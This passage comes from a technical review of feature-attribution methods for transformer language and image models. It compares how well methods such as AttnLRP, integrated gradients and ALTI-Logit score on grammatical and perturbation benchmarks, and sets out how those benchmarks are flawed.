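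Arras and colleagues provide similar evidence for language models, using a grammatical task with a known answer. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural. Each method explains the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and it succeeds if the subject is among the two tokens it scores highest. Their dataset has about 29,000 natural sentences, and they counted only those where the model chose the correct verb form.

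| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |
| Gradient × Input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Size of the gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Relevance propagation, frozen attention | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7% | 69.0% |

On GPT-2 small, Gradient × Input did slightly worse than random scores. Relevance propagation with frozen attention, which changes only a few of the gradients to conserve the total, did far better on all three models and on the larger version of each. On GPT-2 XL, for example, its success rate was 82.3%, compared with 32.1% for Gradient × Input.

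The table gives much less support to the idea that methods score better when they come closer to conserving relevance. AttnLRP, whose softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance, beats the frozen version on BERT and Llama. ALTI-Logit does best on GPT-2, although it leaves the feed-forward terms undistributed. Even the size of the gradient, which is never negative and has no required total, ties with AttnLRP on BERT-base. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the best method depends on the model family.

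### High results with the wrong total

Mehri and colleagues also measured how far each method's scores were from the total they should have, using 100 images per model. Alongside the results of hiding the highest-scored patches, averaged over the same seven models, the gaps are:

| Method | Gap in the total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 6.2 | 32.1 |
| Gradient × Input | 8.3 | 30.7 |
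| AttnLRP | 13.6 | 44.9 |
| DecompX without biases | 199.1 | 42.0 |
| Ali and colleagues | 216.1 | 39.8 |

The two methods with the smallest gaps score lowest in the tests. A few models inflate the largest average gaps, especially EVA2-S, where the rules of Ali and colleagues had a gap of 1,233. But even on that model, those rules scored 48.0, while integrated gradients, with a gap of 4.8, scored 34.8.

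These gaps also show that a method can satisfy an axiom on paper but not in an experiment. Mehri and colleagues computed integrated gradients with 50 steps, which left an average error of 6.2, so the low result doesn't show how complete scores would perform. They also used the version of DecompX without biases, which isn't meant to be complete.

On ViT-B, another image model, GenAtt averaged 53.4 across four datasets without any repair, while repaired Gradient × Input averaged 38.1. Raw attention, which fails nearly every axiom, averaged 43.1. Repaired FullGrad+ scored best, averaging 62.8.

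FullGrad+ scores also add up to the wrong total, though for a less serious reason. In a repaired network with twelve layers and no biases, the scores at each layer sum to the output, so adding up all the layers gives twelve times the output. Dividing by twelve would correct the total without changing the ranking. But in the upper layers, the vector at each position contains information from other patches, so its score is not the contribution of one patch, and a patch that never affects the output could still get credit.

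Position-aware relevance propagation offers a more direct example of a gain from breaking conservation. Bakish and colleagues justify their method partly by its conservation of relevance, but their final scores keep only the positive contributions. They tested it on a version of LLaMA-2 7B trained to classify IMDB reviews:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 |
| Positional relevance only | 0.771 |
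| Position-aware method | 0.796 |
| Position-aware method without separate positive sums for each layer | 0.759 |

Without the separate positive sums, the method does worse than the AttnLRP baseline it builds on. Its gain over AttnLRP therefore depends on a step that stops the scores from adding up to the correct total.

The gains were smaller on Llama 3 8B without extra training. The result rose from 0.365 to 0.377 for multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 for predicting the next word. For Tiny-LLaMA, Bakish and colleagues report a 51% reduction in one error measure, but that figure is for the version with positional relevance only. The full method reduced the error from 8.065 to 4.915, a 39% reduction.

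Results on images were mixed. On the smallest of three versions of the image model DeiT, the method did better than AttnLRP when the test removed the lowest-scored patches first, but worse when it removed the highest-scored first.

### What the tests leave out

Multiplying all of a method's scores by ten would not change its result in any test so far. Perturbation tests use only how the scores rank the tokens, correlation does not depend on scale, and the grammatical task uses only the two highest-scoring tokens. Completeness can therefore improve these results only by changing the scores relative to one another. The experiments are weak evidence against completeness for someone who needs the scores to add up to the quantity being explained.

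Leave-one-out is also an awkward reference for judging complete methods, because it isn't complete itself. Take the review in which either "wonderful" or "superb" is enough to raise the output by 1, and include a third word, "fine", which adds 0.1 on its own:

| Word | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | 0 | 0.5 |
| "superb" | 0 | 0.5 |
| "fine" | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The correlation between the two columns is −1, the worst possible, although the Shapley values satisfy all four of Shapley's axioms. Long reviews probably contain many such repetitions. You et al. suggest that freezing attention helped less on IMDB because of related words in its longer texts.

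The same example shows why leave-one-out can do badly in a perturbation test. Removing words in order of their leave-one-out scores takes out "fine" first, which lowers the output from 1.1 to 1, and removing the next word leaves it at 1. The Shapley order removes "wonderful" and "superb" first, which lowers the output to 0.1. In the experiments on BERT, leave-one-out had a smaller gap between the two directions of removal than either form of relevance propagation, and on IMDB its gap was less than half as large.

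Block size may contribute to the IMDB result. To save time, You and colleagues removed tokens in blocks of 16 on that dataset, but they computed the leave-one-out scores one token at a time.

Which of two methods does better can also depend on the test, so reporting only one test could favor either method. On SST, the rules of Ali and colleagues have the higher correlation with leave-one-out, 0.52 against 0.22, but AttnLRP has the larger gap, 0.83 against 0.79. AttnLRP does better when the highest-scored tokens are removed first, while the rules of Ali and colleagues do better when the lowest-scored tokens are removed first.

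Every perturbation test also depends on how it removes a token. In the two-token head with embeddings of (ln 3, 4) and (0, 2), three common ways of removing a token lower the output by different amounts:

| Way of removing the token | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Mask it in attention | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Set its embedding to zero and recompute attention | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Set its embedding to zero and keep the attention weights | 3 | 0.5 |

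The second token lowers the output under the first kind of removal and raises it under the other two. A test based on the last row favours methods that freeze attention, because their scores of 3 and 0.5 match it exactly.

In a real model, all three kinds of removal can produce inputs unlike the training data. You et al. acknowledge that this may affect their leave-one-out scores. A method could then do well by finding the tokens whose removal disturbs the model most, even if those tokens contributed little to the original prediction.

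The grammatical task doesn't require removing tokens, but researchers have to assume which token the model should use. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark by Ferrando and colleagues had marked the first subject in each sentence, which isn't always the subject of the verb being tested. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81, on a measure based on how highly a method ranks the subject. The next best method scored 0.71, so the correction changed ALTI-Logit's score by more than the gap between the two methods.

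A faithful method could fail a test even when the test's labels are correct. In "These keys are", a model might get the plural from "These". A faithful method would then give "These" the highest score, but the test might expect "keys".

### Controlling how much text remains

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports another problem in a test designed for text generators. The test scales each token's score to between 0 and 1 and keeps the token with that probability. It replaces the embeddings of the tokens it doesn't keep with zeros, then measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change.

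A method with higher average scores keeps more words, which helps it in the part of the test that measures whether the kept words are sufficient for the prediction. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a sufficiency result of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and had a result of 0.089.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, scores of 0.75 and 0.25 keep one token on average. Squaring them gives about 0.56 and 0.06, which lowers that average to 0.625 tokens. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combine the results into one number. For the comprehensiveness part, they instead remove high-scored tokens and measure how much the prediction changes.

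The paper that introduced Grad-ELLM tested nine methods on one Llama and one Mistral model, using three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. Grad-ELLM combines gradients with attention and discards negative contributions, so its scores need not add up to the output. It had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models. On one model, it averaged 0.919, but its lead came entirely from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and raw attention 0.57. On the other model, it led DeepLIFT by only 0.520 to 0.517.

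With the correction, random scores no longer do well on sufficiency, but integrated gradients still do not clearly beat raw attention. Integrated gradients averaged 0.504 and raw attention 0.493 on one model, and 0.458 and 0.461 on the other. On one of the models, integrated gradients merely matched random scores for comprehensiveness, at 0.499. Huang and Chan computed integrated gradients with just 16 steps, so the scores may have been far from satisfying the completeness axiom. They also found that most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the text.
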